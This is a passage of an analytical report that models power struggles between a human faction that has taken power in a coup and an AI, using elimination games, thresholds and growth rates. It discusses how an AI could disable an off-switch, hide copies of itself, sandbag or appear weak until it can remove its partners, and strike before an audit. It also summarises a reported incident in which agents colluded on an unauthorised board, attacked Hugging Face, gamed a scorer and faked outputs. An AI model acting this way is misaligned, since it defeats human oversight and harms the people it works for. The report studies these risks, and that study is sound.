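Now suppose that the AI is a player. Under majority rule, a pair of unequal players breaks up because the stronger one can win alone. In the baseline model, this holds whether the stronger player is the human faction or the AI. For example, a faction with a power of 3 removes an AI with a power of 2, and an AI with a power of 4 removes a faction with a power of 3.

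The faction could remove the AI by shutting it down, deleting it, or retraining it to remove its aims. The AI could have the faction's members arrested or killed, or lock them out of every important system. It could also stop carrying out the leader's orders but leave him his palace and title, in which case outsiders might not notice the change.

An outsider whose power still counts can protect the weaker member of a pair, as in the democratic version of the junta game. After an AI-enabled coup, the public would be the obvious outsider to do this, but Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their effect once AI systems can do the strikers' work. The more of the country the new rulers have automated, the less able outsiders are to protect either member of the pair.

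### What sets the threshold between humans and an AI

Unlike in the baseline, suppose an attacker needs more than a share α > 1/2 of the two sides' combined power to win. Neither side can then remove the other as long as the stronger has at most α/(1 − α) times the power of the weaker.

Between armed officers, α depends on things like walls and guards. Between a faction and an AI, it would depend on how easily each could disable the other, and several features of AI systems affect this.

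The first is an off-switch. If the faction can cut the electricity to the data centres where the AI runs, it can win with little other force. An AI that has copied itself to computers the faction doesn't know about is much harder to remove, since the faction has to find every copy. The copies might also disagree with each other, in which case the AI is several players. The faction's members can't copy themselves, but they can disperse, stay off networks, and keep weapons that no computer controls.

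Either side could disarm the other. The faction might cancel the AI's access to drones and bank accounts, or the AI might lock the faction out first by changing the passwords. The philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may make decisions within nanoseconds. If so, an AI could complete a lockout before anyone in the faction had read the first alert, so it would need a smaller advantage over the faction.

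How easily each can replace the other also matters. A faction whose electricity grid and police run on the AI can't switch it off without losing control of the country, at least until a substitute is ready. This dependence protects the AI by reducing what the faction gains from a purge, though it doesn't change whether the purge would succeed.

The two sides need not face the same threshold. Write αF for the share of their combined power that the faction needs to remove the AI, and αA for the share that the AI needs to remove the faction. The pair holds if the faction's share f satisfies

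1 − αA ≤ f ≤ αF.

This extension is this report's own. If both thresholds are 0.75, neither player can remove the other as long as the faction has between 25 and 75 percent of the power, so the pair is safe. Suppose instead that an off-switch lowers the faction's threshold, αF, to 0.3, and that the AI's threshold, αA, is 0.6. The faction can then remove the AI if the faction's share is above 30 percent, and the AI can remove the faction if that share is below 40 percent. No division is safe, and if the faction's share is between 30 and 40 percent, whichever player moves first can remove the other. In general, a safe division exists only if the two thresholds add up to at least 1.

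So an off-switch protects the faction but can make the partnership less stable, because the AI has a reason to disable the switch before anyone uses it. Goldstein explains that the two sides would struggle to settle the matter by agreement, because accepting an off-switch weakens the AI and leaves it relying on the other side's restraint from then on. He finds the same difficulty with an AI's freedom to improve itself, because even a limited concession strengthens the AI somewhat in later negotiations.

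### If the AI keeps gaining power

The calculation so far holds the two powers fixed. An AI's power could grow because it runs on more computers, because its developers improve it or because it improves itself. Suppose the AI starts out much weaker than the faction, its relative power keeps doubling, and both sides have the same threshold α.

At first the faction can remove the AI. Once the AI has at least (1 − α)/α times the faction's power, neither can remove the other. Once it has more than α/(1 − α) times the faction's power, it can remove the faction. Between these two points, its relative power doubles

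2 × log₂(α/(1 − α))

times.

| Threshold α | AI's share of the combined power while the pair is safe | Doublings from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exactly 50 percent | 0 |
| 2/3 | 33 to 67 percent | 2 |
| 0.75 | 25 to 75 percent | About 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 to 90 percent | About 6.3 |

(The formula and the table are this report's own calculation.)

If relative power doubled every year, a threshold of 0.75 would keep the pair together for a little over three years, and a threshold of 0.9 for a little over six. Better defences add little time against steady growth, because doubling the power ratio at which a partner is safe keeps the pair together for only two more years. If the two were already equal when they took power, all these times would be halved.

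Only the AI's growth relative to the faction's matters. A faction that also controls obedient AI systems might keep pace with the AI, and if the AI's growth levelled off within the safe range, the pair could last indefinitely.

No published trend in AI capability measures power in the models' sense, so nobody can use the table to predict when anything will happen. Published trends track things like test scores or how accurately a model predicts text. Goldstein says there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of questions a system answers correctly into its chance of winning a conflict. The number of copies is no better as a measure. Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each were as efficient as the human brain, but doubling the number of copies doesn't necessarily double a system's power, because they may all have to share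 the same few robots.

Growth may also come in jumps. Goldstein discusses research in which models trained with more computing power suddenly succeeded at tasks they had previously failed. At a threshold of 0.75, the safe range spans a ninefold increase in relative power, so a single tenfold jump could take the AI from being removable to being able to remove the faction (this report's calculation).

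Foresight makes things worse. In the elimination game, the faction's last chance comes just before the AI enters the safe range, when the AI still looks like the junior partner. At α = 2/3, the faction can win only while it is more than twice as strong as the AI. An AI that understood this would have an incentive to seem weak until it reached the safe range.

Goldstein reaches a related conclusion about AI and humanity as a whole, using a model in which war is a costly gamble. Because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, there is always a peaceful division that both would prefer. But if one side is becoming stronger, it can't commit to keeping today's division later. The declining side may then start a preventive war while its chances are still good, or the rising side may strike first because it expects this.

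Suppose the faction has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 10 percent chance from next year on. The pie is worth 1 a year for eleven years, and a fight permanently destroys a tenth of it. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 11, or about 6.9, to the faction. If it waits, the AI can give it at most the whole pie this year. From next year on, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the pie by fighting, so it will never leave the faction more than 19 percent. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.19, or 2.9, to the faction, so it attacks. A binding agreement to give the faction 7.5 of the 11 would leave both better off than a war (this report's own calculation).

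In this example the faction would attack even if its chance of winning now were only 30 percent. A threshold rules out such gambles, because a side with less power than the threshold always fails. So the safe range is safe only to the extent that both sides are sure an attack would fail.

### Assumptions that may not hold

In the elimination game, every player prefers the smaller of two coalitions that include him, because his share is larger. Goldstein gives a reason to expect this of an AI too. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. But the AI wouldn't necessarily do whatever it took to get the last few percent. An AI that wanted something modest, such as enough computing power for a large project, might already have it and gain nothing from a purge.

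In the model, an officer who has lost his place doesn't care who rules. An AI with aims for the world outside itself might care a great deal about what happens after its removal, and might accept being shut down if its successor had similar aims. A faction could then remove it without a fight, but the new system would still have similar aims.

The assumption that everyone knows everyone's power seems the weakest. Goldstein lists several reasons why an AI and its human opponents might disagree about who would win. They have never fought, they might use very different weapons, and they may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects some people to assume that an AI could never be more than a docile servant, which amounts to putting their chance of victory at 100 percent.

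An AI could add to the confusion by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. In a discussion of AI testing, Finnveden says that sandbagging is harder to deal with when testers can't reliably recognise good performance or have only a few results to go on. Both conditions apply to an AI's ability to overthrow its partners, because the faction can't test that ability repeatedly and might not recognise a clever first move as an attack.

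Mistakes about power could break up a pair that would otherwise be stable. At α = 2/3, a faction with 60 percent of the power is too weak to remove the AI, but if it believes it has 70 percent, it will try. In the elimination game, a failed proposal has no consequences, and the next player makes a proposal. In reality, a failed attempt would show the AI what its partner intends, and the AI would presumably start hiding copies of itself or looking for a way to strike back.

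A purge may not be final either, because a hidden copy of the AI could return years after the faction thinks it has deleted the AI. The copy would have its own reason to retaliate, since it has the victim's aims and is trying to recover its own position. In human coalitions, the victim's friends may not want to risk their lives for a dead man. In the earlier calculation, an 8 percent chance of overthrow in each period was enough to deter a patient partner with 60 percent of the power. A faction that thinks a copy is that likely to return has good reason to leave the AI alone.

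Removal is more likely to be permanent for the faction than for the AI, because the faction's members can die and nobody can restore them from a backup. An AI that successfully purges the faction therefore faces less risk of retaliation than a faction that successfully purges the AI.

### Is the partner worth keeping?

Under the earlier productive-partner condition, the stronger side keeps a partner who adds at least as much as he takes, even if it could remove him.

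When the faction is stronger, it seems to have a reason to keep the AI, which may be doing most of the country's work. Suppose the faction has 70 percent of the power, and so takes 70 percent of output, and the AI's help triples output from 1 to 3. The faction gets 2.1 by keeping the AI and 1 by ruling alone. But it may also be able to train an obedient system to do the same work. That system would take no share, so the faction would do better with it if output was above 2.1, or 70 percent of what the AI made possible (this report's own calculation). A somewhat inferior tool could therefore replace the AI. The AI is safer if nobody else can do its work, or if the faction can't be sure that the replacement would be obedient.

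When the AI is stronger, it keeps the faction only if the faction adds at least as much output as it takes. In one respect, this condition becomes easier to meet as the AI grows stronger, because a weaker faction takes a smaller share. An AI with 99 percent of the power keeps the faction if output would fall by at least 1 percent without the faction.

But the faction's contribution would probably shrink as well. In discussing experiments where people supervised AI models, Finnveden suggested that the pairing worked because humans and AIs had complementary skills. He sees no reason for AIs to gain so much from being paired with humans once they are broadly more competent. If he is right, the faction will need to offer something that depends on who its members are rather than on their skills. Foreign governments might recognise a human president but not a machine, and some soldiers might obey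 only a person.

Even this may not earn the faction a full share. An AI that needed a president's signature could keep one well-rewarded president and dismiss everyone else, or reward him much less than his share of the power would suggest.

Goldstein similarly mentions that a rising country may have less reason to demand new terms if it already gains from trade. He also limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. The productive-partner condition needs the same caution. When one side holds 99 percent of the power, the faction's cost and the damage it could do are both tiny, so a small error in either reverses the prediction.

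A very competent AI also poses the same problem as Egorov and Sonin's vizier, whose skill makes him dangerous. The table extends the earlier example, in which 30 percent of plots were strong and joining a successful one was worth 8 to the vizier.

| How often the deputy judges a plot correctly | What loyalty must be worth to him |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 |
| 70 percent | 4 |
| 90 percent | About 6.4 |
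| 99 percent | About 7.8 |

By this report's own calculation, the faction has to offer a nearly infallible AI almost as much as the AI could gain by betraying the faction, and an AI that can take power by itself doesn't need an enemy's plot to join.

Long service is also weak evidence of loyalty in such a deputy, because a highly competent traitor would wait for a plot that was going to work, rather than join one that fails and gives his master a warning, as an incompetent traitor sometimes does. An AI with narrow abilities would be the equivalent of the gifted finance minister who can't judge plots, but Forethought is concerned with systems that surpass human experts at strategic planning as well as administration.

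The comparison between an AI and a vizier is limited because developers try to shape an AI's aims, whereas a ruler can't redesign his vizier's ambitions. If developers succeeded in making loyalty to the faction the AI's only aim, the faction wouldn't have to offer it anything for its support, and the AI would again be a tool rather than a player.

### Would an AI keep its human allies?

In an online discussion of the Forethought report, Finnveden and another commenter debated whether a human takeover makes a later AI takeover less likely. They disagreed about what people could infer from a successful coup about the AI that made it possible.

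Finnveden thought the remaining risk would be much lower, partly because AIs capable of taking over a country had apparently "handed the power right back" to the person who gave the orders. This would be strong evidence of obedience, because an AI that wanted power for itself would hardly get a better opportunity. Coup leaders have to trust the AI to seize power, and they can't easily use other people to control it, since most people oppose the coup.

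The other commenter found this evidence weaker. Humans who had helped a misaligned AI take over the United States would probably still be useful to it the next day. The AI might keep working through them while it gathered more power, and drop them later. The commenter saw stronger evidence pointing the other way, because a world that had allowed someone to seize a leading country had probably also neglected basic work on making AI safe.

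The commenter also expected an international race to develop AI to continue after the coup and encourage recklessness. Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could probably end the race soon afterwards, but accepted that this would not work if the race was very close.

Finnveden largely conceded the main point. He described a case in which the AIs are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader for the time being because that is convenient in international politics, and the leader believes he is in charge. Finnveden said that whether this counts as a human or an AI takeover is a matter of definition. If it counts as an AI takeover, his original argument still holds, because a real human takeover would still be evidence of obedience. If it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover remains quite likely.

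The productive-partner condition supports the commenter's view that an AI need not act at once. An AI strong enough to seize one country may still need people to represent it to other countries, in which case removing the faction early would be a mistake. For months or years, the faction would see the same behavior from an obedient AI as from one waiting to act against it.

How much the faction should learn about its AI from still being in power depends on how likely a misaligned AI would be to wait. Suppose the faction initially thinks its AI is equally likely to be a tool, which would certainly hand power back, or a player with other aims. If only one in ten such players would also hand it back for the time being, the faction should now be about 91 percent confident that its AI is a tool. If eight in ten would, the faction should be only about 56 percent confident (this report's calculation).

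However, waiting is risky for the AI. While it still needs the faction, the faction can examine it, retrain it or build a replacement, and a single discovery could end its chances. An AI that was already strong enough to rule alone and faced an effective audit next month would have good reason to strike immediately. Finnveden's inference is therefore more convincing the less the AI needed humans and the more likely they were to find out what it wanted.

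## When the faction or the AI is several players

The officials in a faction may fear each other as much as they fear the AI, and the faction may depend on several AI systems with different aims. Treating the faction or the AI as several players instead of one can change who survives, even if nobody's power changes. The calculations in this section are this report's own. They use majority rule unless stated otherwise and ignore exact ties in power.

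### Two humans and an AI

Suppose the faction consists of Officers 3 and 4, named by their powers as before, and the AI has power x. If the officers act as one, their combined power is 7, so they remove the AI if x is below 7, and it removes them if x is above 7.

If the officers act separately, there are three players. No pair would last, so all three stay unless one of them is stronger than the other two combined.

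| AI's power | Example | If the officers act as one | If they act separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.5 | They remove the AI | Officer 4 rules alone, with 4 against 3.5 |
| 1 to 7 | 2 | They remove the AI | All three stay |
| Above 7 | 8 | The AI rules alone | The AI rules alone, with 8 against 7 |

When x is 2, the total power is 9 and nobody has more than half of it, so all three stay. Officer 4 gets 44 percent of the pie, Officer 3 gets 33 percent and the AI gets 22 percent.

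Without the AI, Officer 4 would remove Officer 3. The partnership also depends on the AI having aims of its own. If the AI obeyed Officer 4, Officer 4 would have 6 against 3 and would rule alone. If it obeyed Officer 3, Officer 3 would have 5 against 4 and could do the same.

The AI benefits from the officers' division too. While its power is below 7, they could remove it together, but Officer 3 won't help because he would be removed next. If the AI is growing and he expects it to pass 7 soon, he will lose his place whatever he does, and can only influence when that happens and who removes him.

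### Three humans and an AI

With Officer 5 added, the three officers have a combined power of 12. If they act as one, they remove any AI weaker than that. If they act separately, the outcome for the AI changes three times as its power rises.

| AI's power | Who rules | AI's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | {3, 4, 5} | Nothing |
| 1 to 5 | Officers 3 and 4 and the AI | 13 to 42 percent |
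| 5 to 12 | {3, 4, 5} | Nothing |
| Above 12 | The AI alone | Everything |

We check these outcomes with the recursive rule, which picks the weakest subgroup that can win and would last. No pair would last, so unless one player can win alone, the candidates are the four possible trios. A trio lasts if its strongest member is weaker than the other two combined.

If the AI has power 0.5, the total is 12.5 and a purge needs more than 6.25. Every trio has enough power, but none that includes the AI would last, because the AI adds too little to stop the stronger officer from purging the other two members. In the trio with Officers 4 and 5, for example, Officer 5 has power 5 and the other two together have only 4.5. The ruling coalition is therefore {3, 4, 5}, which excludes the AI.

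With an AI of power 2.5, all four trios can win and would last. The weakest trio is the AI with Officers 3 and 4, which has a total power of 9.5, compared with 12 for the three officers. This trio purges Officer 5, and the AI stays although it is the weakest of the four players.

With an AI of power 6.5, all four trios could again win and last. But the trio of the AI and Officers 3 and 4 now has power 13.5. The three officers still have 12, which makes them the weakest trio, so they purge the AI. The AI would have been a safe partner for Officers 3 and 4, whose combined power of 7 exceeds its own. They reject it only because Officer 5 takes a smaller share. An AI of power 10 would also take a larger share than Officer 5, and it would be dangerous because it could overpower any two officers.

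With an AI of power 13, the officers' combined 12 is not enough to stop it, so it rules alone.

The officers would disagree about how powerful to let the AI become. Officers 3 and 4 do best when its power is just above 1, which gives them almost 38 and 50 percent of the pie instead of the 25 and 33 percent they get with Officer 5. Officer 5 is safe with an AI of power 8 but not with one of power 3, so he might vote to give a weak AI more resources if he could.

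### When an AI gains by being weaker

An AI of power 8 gets nothing from the three officers, while one of power 4.5 gets 39 percent of the pie. Like the human player who disarmed in the earlier example, the stronger AI would gain by giving up some of its power. For example, it might let the officers permanently take away some of its computers or its control of weapons.

The AI could gain even more by pretending to be weaker. Suppose it has a power of 7.5 but the officers believe it has 4.5. Officers 3 and 4 join it in purging Officer 5, and the AI then uses its 7.5 against their combined 7 to remove them both. If its real power were 6, it could not remove them, but once Officer 5 had gone it would be safe even if they discovered the truth, and it would get 46 percent of the pie.

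In the elimination game, everyone knows everyone's power. The game identifies when an AI would benefit from seeming weak, but it doesn't cover whether the AI could deceive the officers or how they should respond if they suspected it was trying to.

An AI could reach the same position without hiding anything if it joined the officers while it was weak and grew afterwards. At a power of 2.5, it helps Officers 3 and 4 purge Officer 5, who cannot return. It can then grow through the range from 5 to 7, in which the three officers would have purged it, and it can rule alone once it passes 7 instead of 12. Officers 3 and 4 should therefore consider how strong the AI will become before choosing it over Officer 5. If they are patient and expect it to pass 7, they should keep Officer 5.

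### One faction and two AIs

Suppose instead that the humans act as one faction with power 5 and rule with two AIs with powers 3 and 4. If the AIs act as one, their combined power is 7 and they remove the faction. If each AI wants power for itself, the group is the familiar {3, 4, 5}, so all three stay and the faction gets 42 percent of the pie.

A much weaker faction can survive in the same way, as long as it has more power than the difference between the two AIs. With AIs of power 4 and 4.3, a faction with a power of 1 keeps its place, because it and the weaker AI have a combined power of 5 against the stronger AI's 4.3. The faction gets about 11 percent of the pie, much more than it would get if the two AIs acted together.

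The faction loses this protection if both AIs grow enough, even at the same rate, because the difference in power between them grows too. When both have doubled in power, the difference is 0.6, and the faction is still strong enough to make up for it. After another doubling, the stronger AI has 17.2, more than the combined 17 of the weaker AI and the faction, and it rules alone. To stay in power, the faction would have to keep the AIs closely matched, for example by controlling how many computers each one gets.

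### When copies count as one player

Whether two copies of the same AI model side with each other depends partly on their goals. A copy whose goal is to get a certain project finished may be indifferent to which copy finishes it, so it would accept its own removal if another copy carried on. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, both would resist removal, because "keep me running" refers to a different system in each copy.

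Copies of an AI with the same impersonal aim resemble the parties in the early version of the elimination game, where Acemoglu and colleagues let players merge permanently and act as one. The officers would need a binding agreement to do this, but the copies wouldn't, since neither would gain by betraying the other. They would still have to find each other and confirm each other's identity. Their aims could also diverge if developers retrained one of them or gave them different instructions.

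The AIs' aims may also overlap only partly. Let k be how much the weaker AI values the stronger AI's share of the pie compared with its own, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for no preference between them. If the faction has power f and the weaker AI has power a, the weaker AI helps to purge the faction when

k > a/(a + f).

This holds even though the stronger AI will then remove the weaker one and take everything. If the AIs have power 3 and 4 and the faction has power 5, k only has to exceed 3/8, but if the AIs have power 4 and 4.3 and the faction has power 1, k has to exceed 0.8. A powerful faction is easier to betray in this respect, because removing it frees a larger share for the AI that is left. So AIs don't have to share all their aims to act together against humans.

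If copies do compete with each other, their number can determine whether they purge the faction. Suppose a faction has a power of 5.5 and six copies have nearly equal powers of about 1 each. Together the copies are stronger than the faction, but they don't risk removing it because a group of six would break up. Any smaller group that included the faction would also fail, because the faction could overpower the copies in it. Everyone therefore stays. With a seventh copy, the copies can safely purge the faction, because seven is one of the stable sizes for nearly equal players.

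This last result is very fragile. Copies on identical computers might have exactly equal power. Seven exactly equal players are not a stable group, so in that case the faction would survive and one of the copies would lose its place. This sort of arithmetic is not a sound basis for a plan to govern a country, but it does show that disunity among AIs wouldn't reliably protect the humans.

### Evidence from a large group of agents

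An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how copies behave when they can communicate. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation of the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

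Much of what Wijk and colleagues describe looks like the behaviour of a bloc. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail. An agent that was running out of time handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. The researchers noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

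The figure of 700 out of 1,200 probably understates how willing the agents were to join, since some had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent took part. But the 1,200 were a small and unusual fraction of all the agents. Most found the board while looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, so they had a common problem before they met.

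That common problem may explain the agents' behavior better than loyalty does. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the automated scorer that would judge their work, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, though they didn't check these classifications in detail. In some cases of apparent self-sacrifice, the agent also had little to lose. One agent with plenty of budget left agreed to end its run for the others' benefit. It thought it had already spoiled its score, and reasoned "own utility maybe already near zero".

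The agents also showed signs of being separate players. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to delay it, so a third pressed it to keep its promise. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and after a case of accidental impersonation some of them began to sign their messages cryptographically. Members of a perfect bloc might still need signatures to keep out impostors, but they wouldn't have to hold each other to promises.

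It is also unclear how much it mattered that agents were copies of the same model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased model and about 5 percent on another, so cooperation extended beyond copies of a single model. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain much of their behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

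The incident's main limitation as evidence about the elimination game is that the agents had nothing to divide. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them, and one agent's success took nothing from the others. In a ruling coalition, each survivor gains when another member loses their place. The incident is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can work together without permission, but it hardly tests whether they would stay united after winning something that one of them could take for itself.

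The incident is still discouraging for a faction that hopes one AI would warn it about another. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the others outside the group, and none that did so. Some saw no way to report, but a faction could provide one. A faction would also want reliable records of what its AIs were doing, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked in small tests. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, but people checking an AI's strength might rely on the same records.

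Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis behind these findings to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Would a third party help?

If three-person juntas last longer than two-person ones, a human faction and an AI might try to stabilise their coalition by adding a third party. Suppose the AI has power 6 and the faction has power 4. Under majority rule, the AI removes the faction. If they add a third party with power 3, such as an independent army or an AI with other aims, all three stay, and the faction gets 31 percent of the pie instead of nothing.

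The third party has to be in place before the purge. Once it is there, the AI would get 46 percent of the pie instead of ruling alone, so the AI has a strong reason to act before the third party arrives. The third party must also want power for itself. If it is a second AI that forms a bloc with the first, the faction faces a combined power of 9 instead of 6.

As with the officers' bodyguards, a higher threshold α can undo the arrangement by making a pair safe.

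| Threshold α | AI and faction by themselves | With a third party of power 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | The AI rules alone | All three stay |
| 0.60 to 0.67 | Both stay | The third party is purged |
| 0.67 to 0.69 | Both stay | The faction is purged |
| 0.69 to 0.77 | Both stay | The third party is purged |
| Above 0.77 | Both stay | All three stay |

Below 0.60, the faction needs the third party for protection. Above that, the faction and the AI would be safe together without the third party, and adding it can only make the faction worse off. At 0.68, for instance, the AI could safely rule with either of the others, and it prefers the third party, which takes a smaller share, so the faction loses its place.

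A stronger third party creates the same problem. If its power is 5, the faction is purged at thresholds between about 0.67 and 0.73, where it would have been safe with the AI alone. Before inviting anyone in, the faction would therefore need a good idea of how hard it is for one side to remove another (α), which is at least as difficult to measure as power.

Even where a third party helps, it may not help for long. Under majority rule, an AI can remove a faction of power 4 once its own power exceeds 4. With a third party of power 3, the AI's power must exceed 7. If the other two players' power stays the same, the AI needs less than one doubling to get from 4 to past 7.
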